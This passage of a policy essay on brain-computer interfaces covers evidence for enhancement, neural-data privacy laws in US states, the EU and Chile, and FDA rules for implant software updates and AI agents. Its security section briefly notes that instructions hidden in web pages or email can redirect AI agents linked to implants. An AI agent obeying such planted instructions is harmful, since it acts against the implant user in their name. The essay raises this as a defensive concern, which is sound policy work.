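Musk's reasoning is partly sound, since an implant can pick up the brain's command before it reaches the hand. But this shortens only part of the reaction time, because the player still has to see the target and decide what to do, and the decoder takes time too. Professional players also move, aim and choose weapons at once, which requires more than fast cursor control. The forecast could still come true for a simple reaction test, but it seems to have failed as a prediction about competitive gaming by 2026.

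### Why weak evidence does not remove the problem

Oversight matters even while the benefits are small. Few well-informed people would accept brain surgery for them, but people buy enhancement products before there is proof that they work. Lakhan describes how sales of headsets, supplements and brain-training games grew while the evidence remained thin, and electroCore's wellness sales nearly doubled in 2025. Some users will also have little choice. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, mention an EEG headband for monitoring attention that some Chinese schools tried out on pupils, although critics doubted its accuracy.

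Buyers also can't easily detect a weak effect for themselves. Someone who types slightly faster after an operation may be benefiting from practice, hope or a better keyboard. Detecting a gain of 0.19 reliably would take a trial of about 860 people, split between two groups. That is at least four times the number of people who have ever received a permanent BCI for movement. Until someone runs such a trial, a healthy buyer would accept the risks of brain surgery for a benefit that neither the surgeon nor the maker could demonstrate. Independent review matters most when buyers face risks like these without evidence of a benefit. Erler and Müller would require licences for surgeons who implant BCIs purely for enhancement, and certification of the implants, similar to the standards for medical use.

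Tournas and Johnson worry about uses that nobody has assessed. The results make a rush for memory or concentration implants unlikely in the next few years, but they give more reason to worry about cursor control. An implant approved for paralysis would come with published scores that match or beat those of a mouse. A maker or surgeon could cite those scores, and a customer might not ask how they compare with speech.

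The evidence is somewhat reassuring for Saver and Saver. If a company applied to sell an implant for enhancement today, the FDA would have a simple reason to refuse, since no trial has shown a benefit in healthy people that could justify the surgery. Ordinary medical review would be enough to handle that application, but not off-label use.

The dispute over who should judge an enhancement is less urgent than it seems. Binkley and colleagues want a new body to decide what an improvement is worth, but for memory and attention the more basic question is whether there is any useful improvement, which the FDA already knows how to test. Maslen and colleagues would let adults buy a moderate-risk device once its maker had shown some benefit. Read literally, that rule could allow a headset whose gain of 0.19 fades after a day, so it would need a minimum size and duration for the benefit. Judging an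 enhancement's value will become harder if an implant clearly outperforms typing or speaking, because regulators will then have to weigh a real gain against the risks of surgery.

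## Which privacy laws cover data from a brain device

An implant records brain activity whether or not it gives its user an advantage. In the United States, the law that protects those recordings depends mostly on who holds them. A patient's hospital usually holds them first, under medical privacy law, but the maker may store them too, and a healthy user may have no hospital.

### What the recordings can reveal

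Speech implants might pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, as well as attempts to speak. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, a study of four people in the BrainGate trial at Stanford and other centres. Three had ALS and one had paralysis from a stroke. All four had tiny electrode arrays in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

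The participants tried to say seven short words, then imagined, heard and silently read the same words. For one participant, software correctly identified 73 per cent of the imagined words and 98 per cent of those she tried to say aloud. Guessing would be right one time in seven. An imagined word produced much the same pattern of activity as an attempted one, only weaker, so a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also pick up some inner speech.

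Three participants then silently said whole sentences shown on a screen, while a decoder turned them into text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong. With two participants and a 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rate was 26 to 54 per cent.

Private thought was much harder to decode. When two participants counted shapes on a screen without being told to count in words, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. But Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. When they asked participants to think about something like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. The study had four participants, so it is also unclear how far the results apply to other people.

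The researchers tested two safeguards. The first is a silent keyword that unlocks the decoder. In one participant, the system correctly detected or ruled out the keyword 98.75 per cent of the time, which would fit one mistake in 80 attempts. The second is training the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This worked without making attempted speech harder to decode, but they had tried it only on stored recordings.

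Both safeguards limit the decoder's text output but don't change what the electrodes record. Anyone with the raw recordings could train a different decoder on them, so the user also needs rules about who may keep the recordings and what they may do with them.

Devices outside the skull reveal less, though they are improving. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes software that reconstructed sentences from magnetic brain scans of healthy volunteers as they typed them from memory, with 29 per cent of characters wrong. The scanners are far too large to wear. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Jain, 2026) used a more practical 19-electrode headset to record one person reading silently for about 49 hours. The software identified the words more accurately than chance, but not reliably enough to transcribe them. Accuracy was still rising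 with more data when all the recordings had been used. A company that keeps headset recordings for years may therefore learn more from them later than it can today.

### Federal law

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its privacy rules apply to health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and companies that handle patient information on their behalf ("business associates"). A device maker has to follow these rules when it stores brain recordings under contract for a hospital, but usually not when it collects the same recordings under its own agreement with the user.

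A hospital may also give a device maker some patient information without the patient's permission, for example to report a fault or trace a device in a recall. HIPAA generally does not cover the maker's copy.

HIPAA also doesn't cover doctors who never send insurance claims or similar transactions electronically. A private enhancement clinic that implanted devices only in healthy customers who paid cash might therefore never have to follow HIPAA. State rules on medical confidentiality would still bind its doctors, but both those rules and HIPAA would protect a patient at a university hospital.

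Outside HIPAA, the main federal protection comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, thinks this power can cover the collection and sharing of neural data, and that the FTC's rule on reporting health data breaches probably applies too. But the FTC has to argue each case separately. If a company states clearly in its privacy policy that it will sell brain recordings, and then sells them, the FTC can't easily call that deceptive and would have to show that the practice was unfair.

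The *MIND Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would mainly order the FTC to spend a year studying neural data and the gaps in existing law, including HIPAA. The bill would give users no new rights, although federal agencies would later have to follow guidance based on the study when they bought or used neurotechnology. The study would cover a good list of subjects, including the transfer of neural data when a company is sold or goes bankrupt, which could easily happen to a small implant maker. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *MIND Act of 2025*.

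### State laws

Colorado passed the first state law on neural data in 2024, and California followed within months. Connecticut and Montana passed theirs in 2025 and Vermont in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). Delaware's governor signed a sixth law in September 2026. Most of these states added neural data to the "sensitive" categories in a general privacy law.

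| State and start date | What the law covers | Consent | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Activity of the brain and all other nerves, but only if someone uses the data, or means to, for identification | Required before use | HIPAA health records, research data, smaller companies |
| California, January 2025 | Activity of the brain and all other nerves, but not data inferred from non-neural information | Not required from adults, who can ask for deletion and opt out of sale | HIPAA health records, clinical trial data, smaller companies |
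| Montana, October 2025 | Activity of the brain and all other nerves, but not physical effects such as pupil size or breathing | Required, as for genetic data | Companies that do not handle genetic data |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Activity of the brain and spinal cord only; no express rule on inferred data | Required before use | HIPAA health records, research data |
| Delaware, January 2027 | Neural data, and inferences that reveal a sensitive category | Required before use | HIPAA health records, smaller companies |
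| Vermont, January 2028 | Neural data | Required before use | Organisations under HIPAA, research data, smaller companies |

Victory (2025) points out in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* that companies do not normally use neural data to identify people, so Colorado's law may cover very little. A maker that uses recordings to move a cursor would probably fall outside its neural provisions. Montana amended its genetic privacy law to cover neural data but, perhaps by accident, kept the old definition of which companies the law governs. Read literally, that definition would exclude an implant maker that never handles genetic data.

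California's law is broader, but its stricter rules for sensitive data apply only when a company uses the data to infer something about the person. Using brain data to move a cursor might not count as inference. Users still have the right to see their data, delete it, and stop a company from selling it.

Laws that protect neural data are more important for healthy users than for patients. Most state privacy laws already treat information that reveals an illness as sensitive, which would usually include recordings from someone who has an implant for ALS. A healthy engineer's recordings reveal no illness, so without a category for neural data, a company might be free to treat them much like her shopping history.

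Size thresholds are another problem, because legislators wrote them with websites and shops in mind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) explains that Vermont's new privacy law applies to a company that holds sensitive data on at least 3,000 residents, or ordinary data on 35,000. If Neuralink reached its goal of 20,000 implants a year, all in the United States and spread evenly by population, about 38 a year would go to Vermonters. The company would need nearly 80 years to reach 3,000 from implants alone. Vermont forbids companies of any size to sell health data without consent, but that may not help a healthy user. Connecticut has no minimum for companies that process sensitive data, so its law could protect even a single implant user.

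Vermont also passed *An act relating to neurological rights* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), which lists rights to mental privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised changes to mental functions. It contains no definitions, duties for companies or penalties, but an advisory council must recommend further protections and definitions by January 2027. The original bill was much stronger. It would have required deletion of data when a user withdrew consent and let individuals sue, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) adds that the bill dealt specifically with brain-computer interfaces in health care, an area most state privacy laws largely leave out.

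Delaware's law is stricter about sales. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026) reports that a company may sell sensitive data only if the consumer agrees and the sale is strictly necessary for something the consumer asked for. The law applies to companies that hold data on at least 10,000 residents, or 5,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data. Few implant makers are likely to meet these thresholds soon, though a popular headset maker might.

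California went further for employees with AB 1883, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools that collect neural data or recognise emotions (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). The ban on recognising emotions applies whatever the data source, so an employer can't avoid it by using a camera instead of a headset. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, which is small for a large company unless the state counts each affected employee as a separate violation. Employers can claim an exemption for some aviation, defence and security work, but only where a federal law or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

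### Following one person's recordings

Suppose a Connecticut woman with ALS joins a trial of a speech implant. The FDA later approves the device, and she keeps using it as ordinary treatment. Copies of her recordings end up in several places.

| Holder of the recordings | Federal privacy protection | Connecticut's neural data rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trial hospital | HIPAA, and FDA and ethics board rules on research | Exempt |
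| Public research archive, without her name | None in practice | None in practice |
| Hospital giving routine care | HIPAA | Exempt |
| Maker storing data for the hospital | HIPAA | Exempt |
| Maker storing data under its own terms | FTC only | Apply |
| Outside AI service that receives her decoded text | FTC only | Doubtful |

The trial is the most closely supervised stage. Kunz and colleagues needed the FDA's permission, approval from several ethics boards and each participant's informed consent. They then put the neural data behind their results in an archive where anyone can download it, as many researchers do so that others can check their work. The published paper gives each participant's age, sex, diagnosis and month of surgery. Because so few people have a permanent BCI, an acquaintance could probably recognise a participant from these details.

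Tech Policy Press' *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough* warns that matching anonymous brain data with photographs of faces can identify people. This is a danger with head scans, which can show the shape of a face, but not with recordings from a few electrodes. Trial participants have also begun to ask for better protection. According to Newsroom America, a group led by Ian Burkhart published guidelines in November 2026 that urge researchers to protect volunteers' brain data.

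Once the implant is an approved treatment, the patient's recordings become part of her medical record. HIPAA lets the hospital use them for her care, for billing and for its own operations without asking her each time. The hospital needs her written permission for most other purposes. She can ask for a copy of the recordings.

Legal coverage changes most when the maker collects data directly. The implant may keep sending recordings for recalibration long after she leaves the hospital. HIPAA still applies if the hospital hired the maker to do this work, but it probably doesn't if she accepted the maker's own terms when she set up the app, even though the implant, recordings and illness are the same. In that case, the maker would need her consent to process her neural data in Connecticut, and she could have it deleted.

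In most of the 27 states without a general privacy law, she would have no such rights and would depend on the maker's promises and the FTC's willingness to enforce them. Some of the 27, such as Washington, have strong consumer health data laws that would help her as a patient.

The law is least clear when her decoded words reach an AI service. If she dictates a message to an AI assistant through the implant, the AI company receives text that looks typed. The text is arguably neural data, because the implant's maker produced it by measuring her brain, but the AI company wouldn't know where it came from. Connecticut's general rules on personal data would probably still apply. The maker might also want to share raw recordings to train a model. CAFE reported in 2025 that Synchron and the chip company NVIDIA planned a model of human cognition built on brain data. In Connecticut, the maker would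 need her consent to share her recordings for that purpose.

If a healthy person paid a private clinic in cash for the same implant, HIPAA might not apply even on the day of the operation, and her recordings might not count as health data afterwards. In Connecticut, she would have much the same rights against the maker as the patient would. In a state with no privacy law, she would have fewer protections than the patient from the start. FDA approval would not change this, because the agency checks whether a device is secure against hackers but does not decide whether its maker may sell the data.

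### Europe, Chile and UNESCO

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost anyone who processes personal data, so the trial hospital, the maker and the AI service would all have to follow it. It forbids using health data without explicit consent or another specific justification. It does not list neural data as a sensitive category, but it defines health data broadly, and the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive fact are also sensitive. A patient's recordings are clearly health data, and a healthy gamer's might be if they revealed something about mental health. The GDPR's ordinary rules would apply to the gamer's recordings in any case.

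A brain-recording implant for healthy people could fall outside European device law, but the GDPR would still cover its data. In the United States, the FDA would probably claim authority over the implant, but in many states almost no privacy law would apply to the recordings.

Chile's Supreme Court was the first court to rule against a consumer neurotechnology company over brain data. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), by José M. Muñoz, who contributed to a brief for the plaintiff, describes the case. The plaintiff, Guido Girardi, a doctor and former senator, had bought an EEG headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv. Under the free licence he chose, he could not access his own recordings. Emotiv kept users' recordings in its cloud even after they deleted their accounts, and its privacy policy allowed it to share them with others.

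Chile had amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information from it. In August 2023 the court ruled for Girardi and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. *The Last Privacy Frontier*, by SmarterArticles, reports that the ruling was unanimous. The judges also noted that brain activity was once handled only in medical settings, and thought the authorities should examine such devices before allowing their sale in Chile. That recommendation goes well beyond privacy. In the United States, by contrast, a headset that records brain activity and is sold for wellness needs no review before sale.

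The ruling is a strong precedent in Chile but has limited force elsewhere. UNESCO's member states adopted the broader Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) explains that the Recommendation contains no enforceable prohibitions and is valuable as a common starting point for governments' own laws. The Recommendation relies heavily on informed consent, which is a weak protection when users can't know what a company will later infer. For example, a headset buyer who agreed to share "raw EEG" five years ago could hardly have foreseen the decoding of silent reading.

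### Whether neural data needs its own category

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove thinks the new state laws focus on the wrong thing. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), he argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about people's minds from other data. For example, a company can look for signs of anxiety in someone's searches, messages, sleep and heart rate without collecting any brain data. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) makes a related argument about consumer wearables, which can already process data about people's thoughts and feelings.

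Solove also criticises many definitions for covering only the central nervous system, though of the four state definitions that Victory compares, only Connecticut's has this limit. Broader definitions can cover too much. Victory points out that typing involves signals from the brain through the nerves to the hands, so a law that covered all nerve activity without exceptions might treat every keyboard as a source of neural data. Legislators add exceptions to prevent this, but those exceptions also leave out pulse and facial expressions, which may reveal more about someone's mood than a cheap headset could.

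The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigned for several of the state laws, advises states in its briefing note *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* to protect only neural data for now and deal with data inferred from other sensors later. It says all four states that had passed laws by then had considered and rejected the broader approach. Protecting neural data had almost unanimous support, whereas rules on other sensors met opposition from both parties and from the companies that sell the sensors. The American Medical Association also opposes including inferred data in the definition, because it considers such data a distinct category with its own regulatory needs.

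This argument is mostly about which laws can pass, and the votes support it. California's legislature, for example, approved its law with no votes against. But states have since begun to regulate inferences as well. Maryland has treated inferences that indicate sensitive characteristics as sensitive data since July 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *State Comprehensive Privacy Law Round-Up* (2026), and Delaware will do something similar from January. These rules are narrower than Solove wants. An inference that someone is depressed would probably count because it reveals a health condition, but an inference that they are bored or easily persuaded might not.

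The Foundation also says that data from other sensors is much less sensitive than brain data. That is doubtful for today's headsets, since a phone probably reveals more about its owner than a few electrodes on the scalp. The claim is far stronger for implants. Kunz and colleagues used electrodes in the brain to recover some of the words people silently said to themselves, which no watch or browsing history could reveal. A special category for brain data is easier to justify for implants, which few people have, than for headsets, which most state laws will affect first.

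Muñoz would rather regulate the data by its use than by its source. That would avoid most arguments about which nerves the law should cover, and would leave researchers freer to share recordings. *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), a UN News report carried by Global Issues, describes a danger this approach would also address: recordings from gaming or wellness devices could one day become evidence in court. California's ban on emotion recognition at work is already a rule of this kind.

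But rules on how companies use data protect people only if someone can detect misuse. Vermont's attorney general can't easily see which models a company has trained on its stored recordings. For an implant that may pick up inner speech, a limit on how long the maker keeps raw recordings would be easier to check and would also protect users from future decoders.

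## Implants whose software changes after approval

A maker that keeps its users' recordings can train a better decoder on them and send it to implants that surgeons fitted years earlier. Implanting a device off-label requires a surgeon who agrees to operate, a hospital that allows it and someone to pay, but a software update requires none of these. The update gives the device a new ability while the patient and the diagnosis stay the same.

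A software update can't give a healthy person an implant, but it can change what a patient's implant is used for. It can raise the patient's abilities above the normal range, or turn a device for moving a cursor into one that acts through an AI system. The FDA may not have examined either capability when it approved the implant.

### How makers train and retrain a decoder

To train a cursor decoder, researchers typically ask the user to imagine following a dot across a screen. Software pairs the brain activity at each moment with the dot's direction and fits a model that predicts the direction from the activity. The user then steers a cursor toward targets with this rough model. Researchers can then relabel the new recordings as if the user had always been heading straight for the target, and train the model again.

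Decoders need constant recalibration because electrodes shift, some neurons fall silent, and users change how they try to move as they get used to the software. Khajehnejad and colleagues therefore treat a speech implant as a system in which user and software adapt to each other. They want researchers to judge it on its stability between sessions, its delay and the effort of recalibrating it, as well as its accuracy. A single test before approval is less informative for such a device than for a pacemaker.

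Software can also make up for faulty hardware. In the weeks after Noland Arbaugh's operation in January 2024, some of the threads in his brain slipped out of place and his cursor control got worse. Without operating again, Neuralink changed how the software picked out signals from the remaining electrodes and turned them into movement, and his control became better than it had been before the fault. He had reached 4.6 bits per second in an early session and later reached 8. A rule that delayed that update by months would have harmed him.

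Speech decoders need more help, because the signal rarely settles which word the user meant. The decoder estimates many times a second how likely each speech sound is. A language model, trained on ordinary text, then helps to choose between the sentences that those sounds could form. In simplified form, the software gives each candidate sentence a score:

score = (how well the sentence fits the brain signal) × (how likely the sentence is in ordinary language)

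Suppose a patient tries to say "I can't swallow this", and the neural signal fits "can't" three times as well as "can". If the language model rates "I can swallow this" as five times likelier, the system will choose the wrong sentence by five to three. These figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is real, and Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that a language model can come to dominate the neural evidence. A patient who can see the screen may catch the mistake, but by then a nurse who heard it in a synthetic voice may have acted on it.

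The benefit is still large. In a 2021 study, a decoder correctly identified 94 per cent of the characters a paralysed man tried to write by hand, and general autocorrect software raised this to more than 99 per cent.

### Functions that arrive by software

Medtronic's adaptive deep brain stimulation was a well-supervised change. Since 2020, the company has sold the Percept, a stimulator that can also record brain activity. In many people with Parkinson's disease, a brain rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second strengthens when they become stiff and slow. In adaptive mode, the stimulator raises the current when this rhythm strengthens and lowers it when the rhythm weakens, within limits that a clinician sets. It follows a simple threshold rule and does not use a trained AI model.

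The FDA approved the adaptive mode in February 2025, and people who already had a Percept could get it without another operation. The trial behind it enrolled 68 people who were doing well on constant stimulation. Depending on the mode, 79 or 91 per cent met the trial's goal, which was broadly to have as many good hours a day as before. The gain was therefore modest, but the FDA saw evidence on the new function before approving it, and a doctor still has to switch it on for each patient.

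AI assistance can add much more. In 2025, engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) reported on an AI "copilot" that estimates the user's goal as well as the movement, combining decoded movements with information about the task, such as where blocks lay on a table. They tested it with an EEG cap, not an implant, on three able-bodied people and one person with paralysis. The paralysed participant hit 3.9 times as many cursor targets with the copilot as without it. The participant also used a robotic arm to move four blocks in about six and a half minutes, a task they could not finish without the copilot.

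The brain signal had not improved, so the whole gain came from the software. The able-bodied participants also got faster, but a healthy person could use a similar copilot with an ordinary mouse. AI assistance is therefore a much better reason to give a BCI to a paralysed person than to somebody with working hands.

Brad Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive Neuralink's implant. In 2025 he used it to answer questions from a journalist at MIT Technology Review, with Grok, a chatbot from another of Elon Musk's companies, expanding his text into full answers. Smith told the magazine that he had drafted with AI but was responsible for the content. He also described a conversation app, then in development, that listened to the people around him and offered replies in a clone of his old voice. When a friend wanted a gift for a girlfriend who loves horses, the app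 suggested a bouquet of carrots, and Smith chose that reply.

The app keeps him in the conversation, which matters more to him than who thought of the carrots. Who thought of the answer would matter more if a doctor were asking him whether to continue treatment.

In May 2025 Apple made a less conspicuous change that may reach further, announcing that its phones, tablets and headsets would accept BCIs as an input method. That August, Synchron showed a man with ALS controlling an iPad this way. The device also sends the decoder information about what is on the screen, so the decoder can weigh the brain signal against the available buttons. Once an operating system treats an implant much like a mouse, the user can operate almost any app on the device, and no regulator has to consider each one.

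### When a change needs the FDA's permission

A company whose implant has premarket approval must generally apply for a supplement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. The threshold is higher for a device with 510(k) clearance, which needs a new clearance only if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or is a major change to the intended use. Makers initially decide which changes require a submission and keep records of the rest.

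These rules assume that a device stays much the same after sale. In December 2022, Congress made an exception for predetermined change control plans. The maker submits a plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the two together. Changes that follow the plan then need no further application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan include a list of the planned changes, the tests each must pass, and an assessment of the benefits and risks.

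A maker may plan to retrain its model on new data, accept signals from a newer version of the same sensor, or tune the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The plan may include automatic updates, preferably within stated boundaries, and updates that differ from patient to patient, which a decoder needs. By law, every change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA thinks a plan should generally keep the same indication too, because reviewers can hardly judge in advance whether a device would be safe for a new one. A company therefore could not use a plan to extend an implant from people with ALS to healthy people.

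The guidance does not limit performance. A plan to raise cursor speed from 8 to 20 bits per second could qualify because the patients and purpose would stay the same, even though 20 is about twice what able-bodied people typically manage with a mouse. If the FDA accepted such a plan, Musk's idea of giving quadriplegics a faster connection than healthy people have might need no review beyond the original one.

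If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. But the company decides whether an update fits the plan, and the FDA may learn of a departure only at an inspection or in a later application. The law does prevent one kind of gradual creep, because a rival seeking 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a plan must use the version from before the planned changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version.

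Most makers of AI-enabled devices do not use predetermined change control plans, according to a JAMA Health Forum research letter described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology.

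### Language models and agents

The rules are less settled for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it, and MedTech Dive reported the same in September. A speech implant could be an early test of the rules, although its maker might argue that a language model that only ranks candidate sentences does not generate anything.

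In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is not guidance and proposes no policy. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, summarizes the main ideas. Risk would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A device maker that builds on another company's model would have to evaluate the finished device itself. Some AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, may not be medical devices.

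The FDA also asked how device makers could detect updates to a model they do not control. This is a practical problem for implants because an AI company may replace its model several times a year. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from internal records to authorisation before each change. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) lists AI guidance among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, but Covington thinks formal policy on generative AI could take months or years.

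Under an executive order of September 2026, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026). The new name covers the same software, so anyone following the subject on the FDA's website should search for both terms.

### The EU's AI Act

In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 adds to the requirements of device law. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to certify it. An implant for paralysis with a trained decoder would qualify. Its maker would have to control the quality of the training data, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy and security. Much like the American plan, the Act requires a new assessment for substantial modifications but exempts changes that the maker specified in advance and the assessors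 examined at the start.

These duties were due to begin for medical devices in August 2027, but in 2026 the EU's lawmakers agreed to postpone them to August 2028. The Commission's proposed revision of the Medical Device Regulation would go further by moving medical devices into a part of the Act whose requirements apply to them mainly through device law. That would spare companies some duplicate paperwork but leave more to rules that have not been written yet.

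A recording implant for healthy people probably falls outside European device law, so it would not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act on that ground. It might count on another, for instance if it recognised emotions, and the Act's ban on harmful manipulation would apply in any case. But a decoder sold to healthy people could escape the strict rules that could apply to the same decoder in a patient.

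### One cursor implant, three updates

Suppose the FDA has approved an implant that lets people with ALS control a computer cursor. The company first releases a faster decoder, then connects the implant to a general AI agent, and finally opens it to other companies' apps.

The faster decoder raises typical speed from 8 to 12 bits per second. The purpose and the patients are the same, so the intended use has not changed. If the plan covers the update, the company runs the tests it promised and releases it. Otherwise the company needs a supplement. The company is responsible for errors, but patients may find it hard to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval blocks most state-law claims over the design of a device with premarket approval. That protection probably doesn't cover an update that violated the plan.

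The company could connect the AI agent to the implant in two ways. If the user opens the agent with the cursor, as anyone might with a mouse, the implant does what it did before. If the company feeds decoded signals directly to the agent, so that one attempted movement can set off a purchase or a message, the device gains a new function and most likely a new intended use. No change control plan can cover a new intended use. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA counts uncertain bounds of intended use among the risks of generative AI.

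Errors also become harder to trace. Suppose a task takes five selections, the decoder gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, and the agent then acts correctly 95 per cent of the time. If nobody corrects any errors, the task succeeds about 86 per cent of the time (0.98⁵ × 0.95). The decoder causes about two-thirds of the failures, but a user who finds that the agent paid the wrong person would probably blame the agent.

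Apps raise the same issue as the agent. A game that receives only clicks gets the same input from an implant as from a mouse. An app that receives brain signals, perhaps to score the user's concentration, gives the implant a purpose that the FDA never reviewed. The app may escape review, because Congress has excluded healthy-lifestyle software unrelated to disease from the definition of a device. The FDA would then have to act against the implant maker for giving the app access to the signals.

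| Update | New intended use? | Who reviews it | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster decoder | No | FDA, in advance through the plan or through a supplement | Implant maker |
| Agent that the user opens with the cursor | No | Usually nobody | AI company or user, as with any other customer |
| Agent that receives decoded signals | Very probably | FDA, on a new application | Implant maker first, perhaps with a claim against the AI company |
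| Apps that receive only clicks | No | Usually nobody | App developer |
| Apps that receive brain signals | Probably | FDA for the implant, perhaps nobody for the app | Unclear between maker and developer |

European patients may have an easier time in court. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can hold a maker liable for defects that its own updates introduce.

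### Security

An implant that can be updated without surgery could also receive a malicious update. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, still want regulators to require updates without surgery, because fixing a fault would otherwise take an operation. They also want strict checks on who may change the software, encryption of data to and from the brain, and as few network connections as possible. They cite a 2020 comparison in which none of seven earlier designs encrypted its data, though several were research designs, not products. Since that comparison, Congress has required makers of internet-capable devices to submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities.

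Linking an implant to an AI agent goes against the advice to limit connections. An attacker might not need to reach the implant, since instructions hidden in a web page or email can redirect some agents. Using Singapore as a case study, Carter (2026) argues in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* that medical regulators check whether an attack could injure the user but not whether it could change what the user intends. For an implant that only records, this danger lies mostly in what the software does in the user's name.

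### Possible remedies

The cheapest remedy is to log which version of the decoder and of any outside model was running, and whether each action came from the user's signal or from an AI suggestion. Investigators could then tell a decoder error from an error by the AI agent. The FDA currently recommends telling users about changes, for example through a version history, but that would not show which software produced a particular message. Logging would hardly delay anyone's treatment, and storage would cost little because the log can be kept on the user's computer instead of in the implant. The log should leave out the words themselves, since including them would create a record of the user's conversations.

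Regulators could also define more precisely which changes of function require review. Three triggers would cover most of the example above: a new kind of action in the world, a new recipient of brain signals, and a new outside model between the user and the result. These reviews would delay updates. The FDA's ordinary supplement for a significant change has a 180-day review, a large part of the time many people with ALS have left. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes the general objection that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber is a business lobby, but its objection is reasonable in the case of these patients.

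The delay could be shorter for updates that keep the user in control. A decoder repair like Arbaugh's should go out under a plan within days, but the release of an agent that can spend money should wait for evidence. The FDA also asked in its discussion paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. The Breakthrough Devices Program already does this for severely ill patients, and the arrangement suits them much better than it suits healthy buyers.

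Limits on particular uses would be stricter. When approving an implant, the FDA could allow cursor control and text but require the maker to block payments, vehicle control and direct links to agents until it had tested them. Such limits would be the most reliable way to keep an implant's functions from expanding, but they would also take away some of the independence that patients want from the device. A paralysed person may value paying a bill without help far more than a regulator expects. Requiring a separate confirmation before any action that cannot be undone would usually be better than a ban, and would delay most cursor users by a second or two.

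A registry of people with implants, similar to Saver and Saver's proposed register of harms, could also record the software version and the functions in use. If an update was faulty, doctors would know whom to call. Clinics would have to keep the entries current, and the registry should not be public, because the few recipients would be easy to identify. It would not delay treatment, but it would add to the costs of small companies, which could pass them on to patients. A maker with 30 users can telephone them, so a registry becomes worth its cost when there are thousands.
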